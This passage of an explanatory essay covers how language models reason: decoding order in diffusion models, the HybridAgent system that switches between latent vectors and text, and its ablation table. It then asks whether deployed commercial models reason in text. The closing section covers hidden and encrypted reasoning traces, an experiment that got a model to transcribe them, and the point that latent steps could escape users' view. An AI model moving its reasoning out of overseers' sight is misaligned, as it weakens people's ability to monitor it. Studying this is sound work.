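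Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, argue that always filling the most confident blank first reduces variety. In one of their examples, a program could use either of two Python libraries, numpy or statistics. If the model fills in the body of the function first, that code determines which library the opening line must import. They instead selected the next blank at random, giving confident blanks a higher probability. This recovered nearly all of the lost variety in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

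Selecting a word like "Therefore" can change the outcome in an ordinary chain, but in these models the same kind of step may select it only because other words have already settled the outcome. Whether a selection decides anything therefore depends on the words already in place around it. Removing a single word may not change the outcome either, because the surrounding text would lead the model to select the same word again. Macar and colleagues saw something similar when deleted plans reappeared in written reasoning.

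### An agent that switches between vectors and text

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridAgent, a system that reasons partly in vectors and uses text for tool calls and answers. In text mode, it samples tokens as usual. One special token starts the latent mode, in which a small added network converts each hidden state into the next input. These latent steps involve no random draws. The latent mode ends when the converted vector is closer to the embedding of a closing marker than to that of any other token. Unlike Coconut, HybridAgent therefore controls when its latent reasoning starts and stops.

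The 8-billion-parameter HybridAgent scored 43.7% on GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, compared with 38.8% for the best text-only agent trained from the same base model. On MATH500, a set of math problems, HybridAgent scored 84.6%, the best text-only agent 82.8%, and Coconut 51.4%. HybridAgent also used 35 to 55% fewer tokens than comparable text agents, depending on its size.

Zou, Qi and colleagues tested what the vectors contribute by replacing them while the agent worked on MATH500. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

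| Change to the latent steps | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Each vector replaced by its nearest token embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Each vector replaced by the average latent vector | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Vectors taken from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Latent mode blocked, so that all reasoning is in text | 80.4 | 78.8 |

The vectors clearly matter, since replacing them with vectors from another problem cut accuracy almost in half. But rounding each one to a single token lowered accuracy by only one or two points. This makes sense because the added network was trained to imitate the embeddings of the words that the latent steps replaced. HybridAgent's latent mode seems to work much like greedy written reasoning, except that its vectors aren't rounded to exact tokens.

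This is a problem for the idea that discreteness is what makes a step a choice. On that view, HybridAgent would make no choices in latent mode, but would start making them if someone rounded its vectors, although its accuracy would hardly change. (The rounded runs may still take different routes to their answers.)

### What is known about deployed models

HybridAgent is a research system. Zou, Qi and colleagues had to extend existing software to run it because standard serving engines don't support conversations that mix text and vectors. A large developer could write its own software, so the lack of standard support is weak evidence of what the leading companies do.

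OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed how many times the layers repeat, or to have published enough about the architecture for outsiders to check. Anthropic and Google don't seem to have said publicly whether Claude and Gemini use recurrent depth. No leading developer is publicly known to have deployed a model that reasons the way Coconut does.

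Some indirect evidence suggests that commercial models reason in text. Companies often hide the reasoning and return it to customers only in encrypted form. Zou, Qi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, who fed such encrypted traces to a related model and got it to write them out word for word. A trace that a model can transcribe this way presumably consists of tokens. But the result applies only to the models tested, and it can't rule out latent steps that never enter the trace. Users who can't see the reasoning text would probably not notice if a developer replaced part of it with vectors.
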